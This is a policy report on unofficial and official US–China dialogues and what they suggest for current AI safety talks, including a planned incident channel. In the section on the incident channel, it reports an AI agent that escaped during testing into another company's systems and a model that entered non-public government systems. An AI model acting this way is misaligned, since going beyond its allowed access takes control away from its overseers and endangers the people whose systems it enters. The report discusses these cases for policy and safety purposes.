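China seems to have made a similar choice in 2022. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls that it suspended official talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Pelosi's visit. The digital economy dialogue still met on Zoom that December. Cancelling a private video call between experts does little to show a government's anger in public.

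Participants' tolerance of bad relations can run out. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese side rarely cancelled or postponed a nuclear round before 2018, and that even American arms sales to Taiwan usually caused little delay. In late summer 2018, the Chinese side said it was not ready to host the autumn meeting in Beijing. In May 2019, no officers from China's missile force came to Hawaii, for the first time in several years. The Americans gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule the next Beijing round, but it did not. The Americans had been losing patience for longer. In 2016, one US participant warned that this patience was "giving way to skepticism" about whether official talks would ever start.

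It is harder to explain why public reports of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue stopped. CICIR was still allowed to discuss cybersecurity with foreigners in September 2019, when it hosted 42 people in Beijing for the eighth round of a Sino-European cyber dialogue. CICIR's partner in that series, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), says the Chinese government and several European governments supported it. If CSIS and CICIR did stop meeting, the cause was probably US–China relations or the arrangements between the two institutes.

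Governments may be most tolerant of unofficial dialogues just before their leaders meet. The strategic security dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations took place about two weeks before Biden and Xi met in 2023, and again in the week or so before Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The National Committee reports that the Americans in the 2025 dialogue also met China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu. Its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) shows that the digital economy group was meeting in Beijing on the day of the Trump–Xi summit. Three meetings are too few to prove a pattern, but officials preparing for a summit clearly benefit from an early sense of the other side's views.

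### Money

The EastWest Institute, which ran the projects on spam and hacking, closed on 31 January 2021 after 40 years. As late as June 2018, it held two days of cyber talks in Beijing with CIISS and an Indian foundation.

The institute's board decided to close it after a four-month review. College of Charleston (2021), which agreed to house a new institute in the founder's name, published the announcement, which gives the pandemic and related financial problems as the reasons. Bruce McConnell, the chief executive, said that attention and resources had moved from international concerns to "more local and immediate ones". Nobody quoted in the announcement blamed bad relations with China, though an institute seeking donors would have had little reason to do so.

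The board transferred much of the work to other organisations. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took over the dialogue between American and Chinese military figures, and a foundation named after George H. W. Bush took over the one between political party leaders. Stimson Center (2021) promised to relaunch its share within weeks and to employ some of the old staff. The cyber programme went to the Washington centre of an Indian think tank. But the announcement describes that programme only as work with developing countries and research on supply chains, and names no new host for the cyber talks with Chinese institutes, which seem to have ended with the transfer.

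Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for EastWest Studies, Inc*, a list of grants, suggests how precarious this kind of work is. The foundation made four grants to the institute between 2010 and 2020, three or four years apart. The largest was $500,000, and the last, in 2020, was the smallest at $200,000. The list does not show how much went to work on China. A dialogue that depends on such grants can end because a donor's priorities change, regardless of what the US and Chinese governments think of it.

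The nuclear dialogue depended on a single rich funder inside the US government. *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says the talks stalled after the Trump administration pulled the funding in 2019. That is accurate but leaves out that the Chinese side had already missed a turn as host. The funding ended because official tolerance for the talks was failing on both sides.

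Even so, the participants kept meeting for a while without the sponsor. Academics from the two countries met in Beijing in autumn 2019, and about half a dozen Americans went to Shanghai in March 2024 for two days of talks on nuclear weapons. The State Department knew about the Shanghai meeting but sent nobody. That meeting came after a gap of more than four years and was much smaller than the 2014 meeting in Hawaii, which 25 or more Americans attended.

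Some newer talks have support from the Chinese side. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, supported a strategic security meeting in Beijing in December 2025, which a Chinese institute organised with a British mediation group (CUSEF, 2025). Such support protects a dialogue from American budget cuts but gives American critics another reason to distrust it.

### Partners and subjects

The National Committee's two dialogues suggest that a stable pair of institutes does less to keep a dialogue going than one would expect, given that participants take years to trust each other.

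The strategic security dialogue has always had the same Chinese partner, the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says the dialogue meets every 12 to 18 months, "with occasional exceptions", but there was no full round between January 2014 and May 2021. The only meeting in that period was a session lasting most of a day in Shanghai in March 2017, which the organisers arranged because the former defense secretary William Perry was visiting privately. The committee's history contains at least one error, as it lists Chen Shui-bian as the Taiwanese president whom the 2011 delegation met, three years after he left office. The seven-year gap is probably real, though, since an organiser is unlikely to invent a gap in its own series.

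The problem seems to have been on the American side. The committee had run the dialogue with a Stanford–Harvard project that Perry helped found, and that partnership ended in 2017. The talks resumed when the committee took over as sole American host and recruited a former national security adviser and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as the new chairs. These changes don't explain why nothing happened between 2014 and 2017.

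The digital economy dialogue has met every year since it began in March 2019, despite having had four Chinese organisers. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the first was a cyber forum attached to a Chinese security conference, and the current one is an investment body, the China-U.S. Green Fund. The American host has stayed the same. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence who leads the American delegation, also led the security delegation in 2025 when neither of its chairs could travel. Having several people to send and several Chinese institutes willing to receive them may help an American host sustain a dialogue more than loyalty to one partner does.

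An easy subject does not explain why some dialogues survived, either. The digital economy group discusses semiconductors, which are at the centre of the dispute over American export controls, and the security group discusses Taiwan. Both subjects are more contentious than nuclear security, yet the NTI–CACDA group on nuclear security did not meet in person between the start of the pandemic and January 2024, according to NTI.

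None of the three dialogues devoted to cybersecurity has a known round after April 2019, but the subject may not be to blame. One of them lost its institute, another depended on university money, and cybersecurity was on the security dialogue's agenda in October 2025. A broad dialogue can spend less time on a topic when relations are bad and more when they improve, while a dialogue devoted to hacking has nothing else to discuss when hacking becomes too sensitive.

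### The risk to people who travel

Participants from both countries have had reason to fear being stopped at airports. *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears* (Perlez, 2019) describes how two FBI agents stopped Zhu Feng, a Chinese international-relations scholar, as he was boarding a flight home from Los Angeles, took his passport and cancelled his ten-year visa. According to China-US Focus' summary of the report, *F.B.I. Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting U.S. Over Spying Fears*, as many as 30 Chinese scholars and heads of institutes had lost their visas or had them put under review within a year. The FBI suspected them of links to Chinese intelligence.

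But such links are often why Americans want to meet these people. In WJCT's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*, an American scholar who knew Zhu from Track II meetings says Zhu is useful because the Chinese foreign ministry, army and intelligence services value him. A strict visa policy would keep out well-connected participants along with spies, leaving mainly Chinese scholars whom nobody in Beijing listens to. Other American academics told the same reporter that the visa cancellations merely matched China's frequent refusal to give Americans visas.

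The risk in China was worse. On 10 December 2018, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at Washington's request, China detained Michael Kovrig. He was a former Canadian diplomat in Beijing on business for the International Crisis Group, a think tank that studies conflicts. Fifteen American foreign-policy experts said in a joint statement that his detention had a "chilling effect" on people trying to improve US–China relations, according to CHAT News Today's *Foreign policy experts call for release of Canadian in China*.

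*Backchannels to Beijing close as detentions raise fears among old China hands*, an early 2019 South China Morning Post report, describes how differently people judged the danger of travelling to China. Guy Saint-Jacques, a former Canadian ambassador, cancelled a trip planned for March, and Charles Edel, a former adviser to John Kerry, said he would not go. Robert Daly, a former US diplomat, was still willing to travel but would not advise anyone else to. Meanwhile, the Chinese government agency that supervises state companies asked their employees to avoid business trips to the United States and its allies.

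Institutions were less cautious than some of these individuals. A month after Kovrig's arrest, Bonnie Glaser of CSIS said she knew of no American think tank telling its scholars to stay away from China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's arrest of Kovrig, Spavor sends chill through US academics*. In 2019, while Kovrig was in detention, Americans still travelled to China for the digital economy dialogue, the nuclear scholars' meeting and Carnegie's work with Shanghai.

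The effect on who was willing to go may have been larger. Scott Kennedy of CSIS wrote for ChinaFile in 2021, when Kovrig had been in detention for over 900 days, that think-tank scholars were "fair game" if China needed to retaliate. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a specialist recalls inviting five young scholars and scientists to join a delegation to a health forum at the hosts' expense. Two never answered, and three were keen at first but declined within days. Difficult flights were part of the problem, so this is only weak evidence of the effect of fear, but it suggests that a dialogue can keep its well-known chairs and still lose the younger people who would have replaced them.

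Scholars who travel to China still risk detention. In June 2026 China detained Min Zin, a US citizen and Berkeley doctoral student who studies Myanmar, on his way to an academic conference in Kunming. The foreign ministry said it suspected him of espionage. In *China's Transnational Repression Is Being Met With a Deafening Silence*, Kurlantzick thinks the real reason was research that Beijing found inconvenient. Min Zin had accepted an invitation and had visited several times before without trouble, so neither an invitation nor past visits guarantee safety. NTI's nuclear security group still met in Beijing the following month.

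Organisers can reduce the risk by meeting in a third country. A US–China dialogue on AI and security met in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). CISS does not explain the choice, but nobody needed an American visa or had to enter China. Meeting online is safer still, and several dialogues continued that way during the pandemic. But participants in the security dialogue's 2021 and 2023 video rounds agreed that meeting in person was much better.

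### How military talks resumed after 2022

The best-documented case of unofficial talks helping to restore official ones rests on only one official's recollection. Sarah Beran told NPR that the US side tried out ideas in Track II meetings before negotiating the return of the military contacts lost after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore those contacts in November 2023.

Beran was then on the National Security Council, so she knew what her own side had done with the ideas. Her account is better evidence than the usual kind, which comes from participants who hope that the government listened. But she has since been named the next president of the National Committee, which runs several of these dialogues, so she has an interest in their reputation. Neither government has published a record of the ideas.

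There is some indirect evidence that unofficial dialogue helped restore military contacts. Military cooperation was on the agenda of the security dialogue's online round on 30 and 31 October 2023, and the participants thought their discussion provided a foundation for the summit. Beran does not say which dialogues she used, so this may not have been one of them. The presidents might also have restored military contacts without unofficial help, because both wanted something to announce. The safest reading is that Track II helped officials work out an acceptable form for talks that their leaders were becoming willing to hold.

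The official crisis line had failed in the meantime. On 4 February 2023, just after American forces shot down the balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Almost a week later, its defence ministry said it had declined because the United States had not created a "proper atmosphere for dialogue", as Radio Free Asia's *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023) reports.

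Kimmel writes that the PLA did not connect the call, and the ministry's statement makes clear that this was a decision, so better equipment would not have helped. People sometimes describe the call as unanswered, which makes the refusal sound like a technical fault.

Nine days after the balloon came down, the digital economy dialogue held the second half of its fifth round on Zoom. Its members could talk because nobody expected them to answer for the balloon, but for the same reason they could not have given Austin what he wanted. The unofficial route Beran describes took up to fifteen months, from Pelosi's visit to the summit. That may be fast enough to rebuild a channel, but it is too slow for a defence secretary who has perhaps an hour to find out what the other side is about to do.

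### What the missing records hide

Seventeen of the table's 60 cells are marked "unknown", and 11 of those are for the three cybersecurity dialogues. Hosts announce meetings but rarely announce that they have stopped holding them. The Belfer Center planned two further cyber meetings for 2019, but there is no public record of either meeting or of a decision to cancel them.

Some dialogues may have met in years with no publicly recorded meeting. The Shanghai nuclear talks of March 2024 became public only in June, when Reuters reported them. Without that story, the nuclear series would appear to have ended in 2019.

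The gaps probably distort the list of causes too. The National Committee publishes a history of its dialogues, so they take up much of the table and look healthy. The end of the nuclear dialogue is well documented because its Pentagon sponsor paid for a review. An institute that stopped because its scholars were afraid to travel, or because a ministry quietly told its Chinese partner to stop, would have much less reason to say so publicly. Personal risk and official disapproval may therefore have ended more dialogues than the record shows.

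Whether a dialogue survived is also a poor measure of its value. The Carnegie–SIIS project counts as "ended" because it finished its paper. In a review of ten years of unofficial cyber talks, EU Cyber Direct warns that it would be "disingenuous" to restart them without asking whose interests they serve, how someone might exploit them and what official forums have already achieved.

The nuclear dialogue changed a great deal over ten years, though it kept its subject and some of its participants. In 2014 the Chinese participants discussed their missile submarines in much more detail than before. One explained that if the United States could intercept 200 missiles, China would need 300. At the Shanghai meeting ten years later, the Chinese delegates assured the Americans that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan, but they gave no specifics about China's nuclear build-up.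 The Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal had grown by more than 20 percent between 2021 and 2023. According to Santoro, who organised the American side, the Chinese maintained that nothing had changed and that the Americans were exaggerating.

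## What US–China talks on AI exist now?

Several groups of American and Chinese experts meet to discuss AI, and the best documented has met since 2019. The two governments have met much less often. They held official talks on AI in May 2024 and September 2026, and at the second they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither has announced that the channel is working.

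### The unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written just before the first official talks in 2024, describes five years of regular meetings in neutral countries, funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The ninth meeting was in Munich in February 2024. The Dubai meeting of November 2025, which CISS numbered the thirteenth, appears to belong to the same series. If so, the teams have been meeting about every five months, roughly as often as CSIS and CICIR did in their busiest years.

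Few participants are publicly known. The Americans include two former US officials, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman. Hass helped run Xi's 2015 state visit while in government, and Edelman spent years working with a UN expert group on cybersecurity. Their Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS. Brookings calls the participants national security technology experts, but its accounts name nobody from an AI company.

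By early 2024, the two teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and stay under appropriate human oversight or control. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Their main joint publication is a glossary. The teams began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". For each term, they compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies instead of negotiating a shared one. This was sensible, because a compromise definition might have hidden the differences that officials most need to know about.

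In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Hass, Edelman argues that unofficial talks are useful partly because governments can deny any connection with the ideas they produce. Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. Hass adds that progress is uneven and some meetings seem to achieve nothing.

Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, told NPR that she took part in several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She liked that participants did not have to reach a public consensus. CSIS covers AI in a broader dialogue on economics, and scientists meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

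### What went wrong in Geneva?

Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and their governments held them in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

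Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. He and Singer both work at American think tanks, so a Chinese participant might explain the mismatch differently. The governments did not hold another round for more than two years.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years by then, and its organisers had hoped it would help prepare for official talks. Yet the two governments arrived without a common agenda. The experts' work either had not reached the people who planned the meeting or had made little difference.

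### Did unofficial talks lead to the nuclear statement?

Retired general Jack Shanahan told NPR that Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

His claim has some support. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams reached the same conclusion, in similar words, at least six months before the presidents did. Few of the cyber dialogues left such a clear record of an idea that governments later adopted.

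But an earlier record doesn't show that the presidents got the idea from the experts. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop", so American officials didn't need persuading, but it is less clear why Beijing agreed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, credits the official meeting in Geneva instead. The experts and the official meeting could both have helped. Chinese leaders may also never have intended to let a machine make this decision, in which case they gave up nothing by agreeing.

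The best confirmation of Shanahan's claim would come from a Chinese official who could explain when Beijing decided to accept the statement and whether advice from participants in the unofficial talks affected the decision. An American negotiator's account of who first proposed the wording would also help. Without such evidence, the claim is plausible but unproven.

### The agreements of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI, but it took about four months to begin.

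On 20 September, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report on Bessent's plans for further AI safety talks in Shenzhen, says he wanted protocols for AI agents that escape control and for misuse by non-state actors. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

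This arrangement gives the AI talks access to senior officials who meet often. It may also expose them to trade disputes, since a breakdown in the trade consultations could stop the AI talks too. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

The governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The table compares what each government has said about AI since then.

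| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Planned work | Testing models before release, human control, alerts | Risks and benefits of AI |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Human control, after the November summit | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control |

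Trump prefers the name "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it for the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both countries' announcements, and the Chinese one refers only to AI. In Xinhua's report of the November summit, Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence". The difference is probably harmless for now, but it could matter if officials have to decide whether a failure in an ordinary AI system belongs in the new channel.

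### What Bessent planned for November

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also wanted to discuss how to keep AI subject to human judgement. He did not commit to slowing AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

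It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a round of the dialogue. No decisions from such a round appear to be public.

Bessent reported a new understanding on military AI, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report includes Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, but no such promise. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the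 understanding would work.

As Bessent describes it, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement, because most major military actions don't involve nuclear weapons. But it may also require less, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision but can hardly be said to control it.

### What is not public about the incident channel

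EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert, or what the recipient should do. Before the September summit, the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House announcement set no threshold.

Two recent incidents show why a threshold is hard to set. During testing in 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open-source model reportedly helped to contain it. In June, during an internal exercise, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records. Neither incident is known to have harmed anyone in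 China, so Washington might reasonably decide that neither concerned Beijing. But Beijing might want to know about any American model that escapes its developer's control.

The channel would also require more of the two governments than the email contact point they set up for cyber incidents in 2016. As Bessent describes it, a government would warn its rival about a failure in one of its own country's models. That government would first have to learn of the failure from the company that built the model, and then accept the embarrassment of telling its rival.

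In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities know most about the risks of advanced AI, but only governments can manage a national crisis. She worries that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and have little time to check. She suggests starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a fuller crisis system.

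### What each side's experts want

Xiao's first priority is preventing non-state actors from misusing AI, especially for cyberattacks and in biology. She also wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, and to discuss AI's effects on children and jobs. Her article is unusually critical of both governments. She complains that Washington calls for cooperation while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing has never published a clear agenda for the talks. As a result, the Americans have shaped many of the proposed topics.

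Concordia AI summarises other Chinese views from around the May summit. Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wants to extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and work out more detailed limits. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing and incidents, but only if they are reciprocal. She writes that China would not accept a place in a review system that the United States had designed alone. CICIR, the research bureau of the Ministry of State Security, published an essay warning that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems.

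None of these writers speaks officially for the government, and experts writing about cooperation may emphasise what foreigners want to hear. NPR reports that in practice the Chinese side has focused more on the stability of its political system and on making its own hardware. But Shanahan says Chinese participants now accept that AI is too important not to discuss, even in areas where they think China is behind.

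American experts prioritise similar dangers. Singer wants the two countries to start with methods for testing models for extreme risks, including "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would bar both sides from revealing how they get models to disclose sensitive data and from sharing specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. Hass mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Edelman adds biological terrorism.

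The Trump administration is warier of anything that looks like international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The dispute over chips

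The disagreement that spoiled the Geneva meeting continues. Many on the Chinese side think the United States can't sincerely ask for cooperation on AI while denying China the chips to develop it. A China Daily editorial made this argument two days after Bessent's speech. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks.

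Singer rejects any deal in which Washington eases the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Xiao makes the much smaller suggestion that the governments avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

The US government did not follow that advice. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI risks. China has not publicly suspended the AI dialogue over the new restrictions, although it suspended the official cyber working group over the 2014 indictments.

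## Which lessons carry over to AI safety talks?

The earlier talks suggest that Americans and Chinese who discuss AI should start with threats from non-state actors, avoid promises that depend on intent, rehearse an incident channel before anyone needs it, agree in advance how to investigate an accident, and send technical people. All five recommendations make sense for AI, though most are harder to follow than they were in cybersecurity or biology. Sending technical people is the hardest, because someone who can explain how to make an AI system safer often also knows how to make it more powerful.

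### Start with non-state actors

The cyber and biosecurity talks usually went better when participants discussed an attacker that neither government had to defend, as in the Belfer Center's exercise and the NTI–CACDA statement. The proposed measures also required neither government to give up much that it valued.

The two governments can agree on the threat from AI just as easily, since neither wants terrorists to use a model to design a pathogen. But the remedies may require them to give up more. Bessent said after the May 2026 summit that the two countries would try to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that users can then modify a model without its developer knowing, which makes the original safeguards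 hard to maintain.

The most direct way to keep such a model away from terrorists is not to publish it. But China would see American pressure not to publish models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the Trump administration encourages open models at home. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore suggest that the two countries work together on making open models more secure and leave open-source policy out of the talks. Non-state misuse is still a good place to start, but the two sides will probably reach a conflict of interest sooner than the biosecurity experts did.

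### Avoid promises that depend on intent

The 2015 cyber agreement covered theft only when the purpose was to help companies compete, but nobody was responsible for judging the purpose. Kimmel thinks the same failure could happen with AI because neither country trusts the other to judge intent.

If anything, intent is harder to judge in AI. American critics accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A researcher testing an American model might send it many of the same questions as a company copying it. Autonomous agents can also do damage that nobody intended. If a developer ignored warnings and its agent then attacked a foreign network, the two governments could argue about whether anyone had "knowingly" supported the attack.

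The two governments would do better to promise something the other side can observe. For example, each could promise to warn the other within a day of learning that an AI agent has escaped into foreign networks. They might still argue about when a government learned of the escape, so the one-day deadline could run from when the developer's report reaches a named office.

Many of the limits people want to place on AI can't be observed in this way. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and that counting a model's parameters reveals little about what it can do. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described to CNBC in November 2026, as AsiaOne reported, has the same weakness, because nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer thought about a target before approving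 it.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Biden and Xi each already supported human control of nuclear weapons before their 2024 statement, and that their officials negotiated only when and where to make it. Such statements need no enforcement, but they change little.

### Rehearse the incident channel

By Chinese accounts, the 2016 email contact point was soon in regular use, but the channels for military and political crises have worked much less well. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after a mid-air collision near Hainan. Calls on the defence ministries' telephone link also require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for software that can copy itself in minutes.

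The contact point regularly received small technical problems that technicians could answer without embarrassing anyone. AI can also produce problems of this kind, such as stolen accounts or newly discovered flaws in widely used models. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and to hold regular exchanges on it between emergencies. They would limit it to technical facts about dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, stolen models and loss of control.

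Developers would have to report these problems before governments could pass them on. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. Elmgren and Koh consider reporting underdeveloped in both countries but don't think the channel should wait for it to improve. They suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has testing agreements with the leading laboratories. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator.

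A rehearsal could show whether the translators know the vocabulary and whether a company can answer a question in the middle of the night, but not whether a minister would let officials answer in a real crisis. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) doubts the value of an AI hotline because of the earlier failures, but considers simulated conflicts one of the most useful Track II activities. Track II groups could run the first exercises now, since neither government has said who will staff the official channel.

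### Agree how to investigate an accident

The Wuhan Institute of Virology cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the outbreak, when its records had become possible evidence against it. The two countries had no agreed procedure for investigating a possible lab accident, so the case shows what can happen without one, though a procedure might not have worked either.

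Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. American investigators joined the Chinese investigation of a Boeing 737 crash in 2022, when relations were poor, under rules that existed before anyone had a reason to blame Boeing or the airline.

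An AI accident would have more in common with Wuhan. The developer under suspicion would hold much of the evidence, and its logs might reveal trade secrets or how capable its models are. However, tampering would be easier to detect in digital records than in laboratory notebooks. A company could immediately give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. If the company later released the logs, investigators could check that nobody had changed them since, though they couldn't be sure that the logs had been complete.

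In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set rules for notification, and review incidents afterwards. The reviews should be separate from the emergency channel, which Elmgren and Koh would not use to determine who was responsible for an incident. A government is more likely to send a warning if the recipient won't treat it as an admission of fault.

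### Send technical people

Technical participants were most useful in the earlier talks when they could carry out what they discussed. An engineer at Comcast or Tencent could block spam, and the director of a high-security laboratory could change its safety procedures.

Few people could do the equivalent in official AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has a structure that combines the ability to evaluate models with diplomatic and national-security authority. R Street objects that the Treasury, which leads the US side, should not be setting technical norms for AI safety.

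The 2024 Geneva meeting also shows that adding technical experts to one delegation is not enough. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese side wanted to reverse American limits on technology and proposed joint AI research projects. American specialists in extreme risks could hardly have agreed to either. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side send senior officials together with technical experts from government agencies.

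Experts also need to feel safe taking part. Xiao writes that researchers should not have to worry that a good-faith technical discussion will make it harder for them to travel later. That worry is reasonable after what happened to the virologists who worked with Wuhan. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries.

### Where AI differs from the earlier subjects

#### Companies control the leading systems

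In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with a group of organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

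Anthropic and the government had each kept Chinese users out at different times. A Chinese expert who wanted to test an American model would need the consent of both. The spam project was easier because its teams included companies from both countries and governments had little reason to interfere.

#### The field changes within months

Anthropic stopped offering Fable 5 to the public after the June order. By mid-July, the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A delegation that had prepared its position in May would have had to start again after each of these changes.

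Among the earlier unofficial projects, the Tianjin guidelines took more than five years to get from a Chinese proposal to a finished text, and the Carnegie and Shanghai scholars worked on their paper for about four. A detailed AI agreement that took as long to write would describe models that few people still used.

One answer is to define incidents by their effects. Elmgren and Koh's definition covers malfunctions, misuse, compromised systems and unexpected behaviour that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. It mentions no particular kind of model, so it should remain usable as the technology changes. But its threshold is high, and the OpenAI agent's escape into Hugging Face's systems would probably not have met it.

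#### Export controls come up at every meeting

American officials have tried to keep chips out of the AI talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent's September proposal left export controls aside. Some supporters of tighter controls want the same separation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tougher controls but thinks they need not rule out cooperation on safety. Other experts link the two subjects but, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, they disagree about whether safety talks require tighter or looser controls.

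The AI dialogue is hard to separate from trade in practice because it takes place within the trade consultations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the latest chip restrictions among the things that could test improved relations.

The chip controls also differ from the sanctions that Washington threatened in 2015, which Beijing could hope to avoid by making a promise about hacking. If Washington refuses to trade chips for safety commitments, the controls give China a grievance but no reason to concede anything on safety.

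### What could the experts give away?

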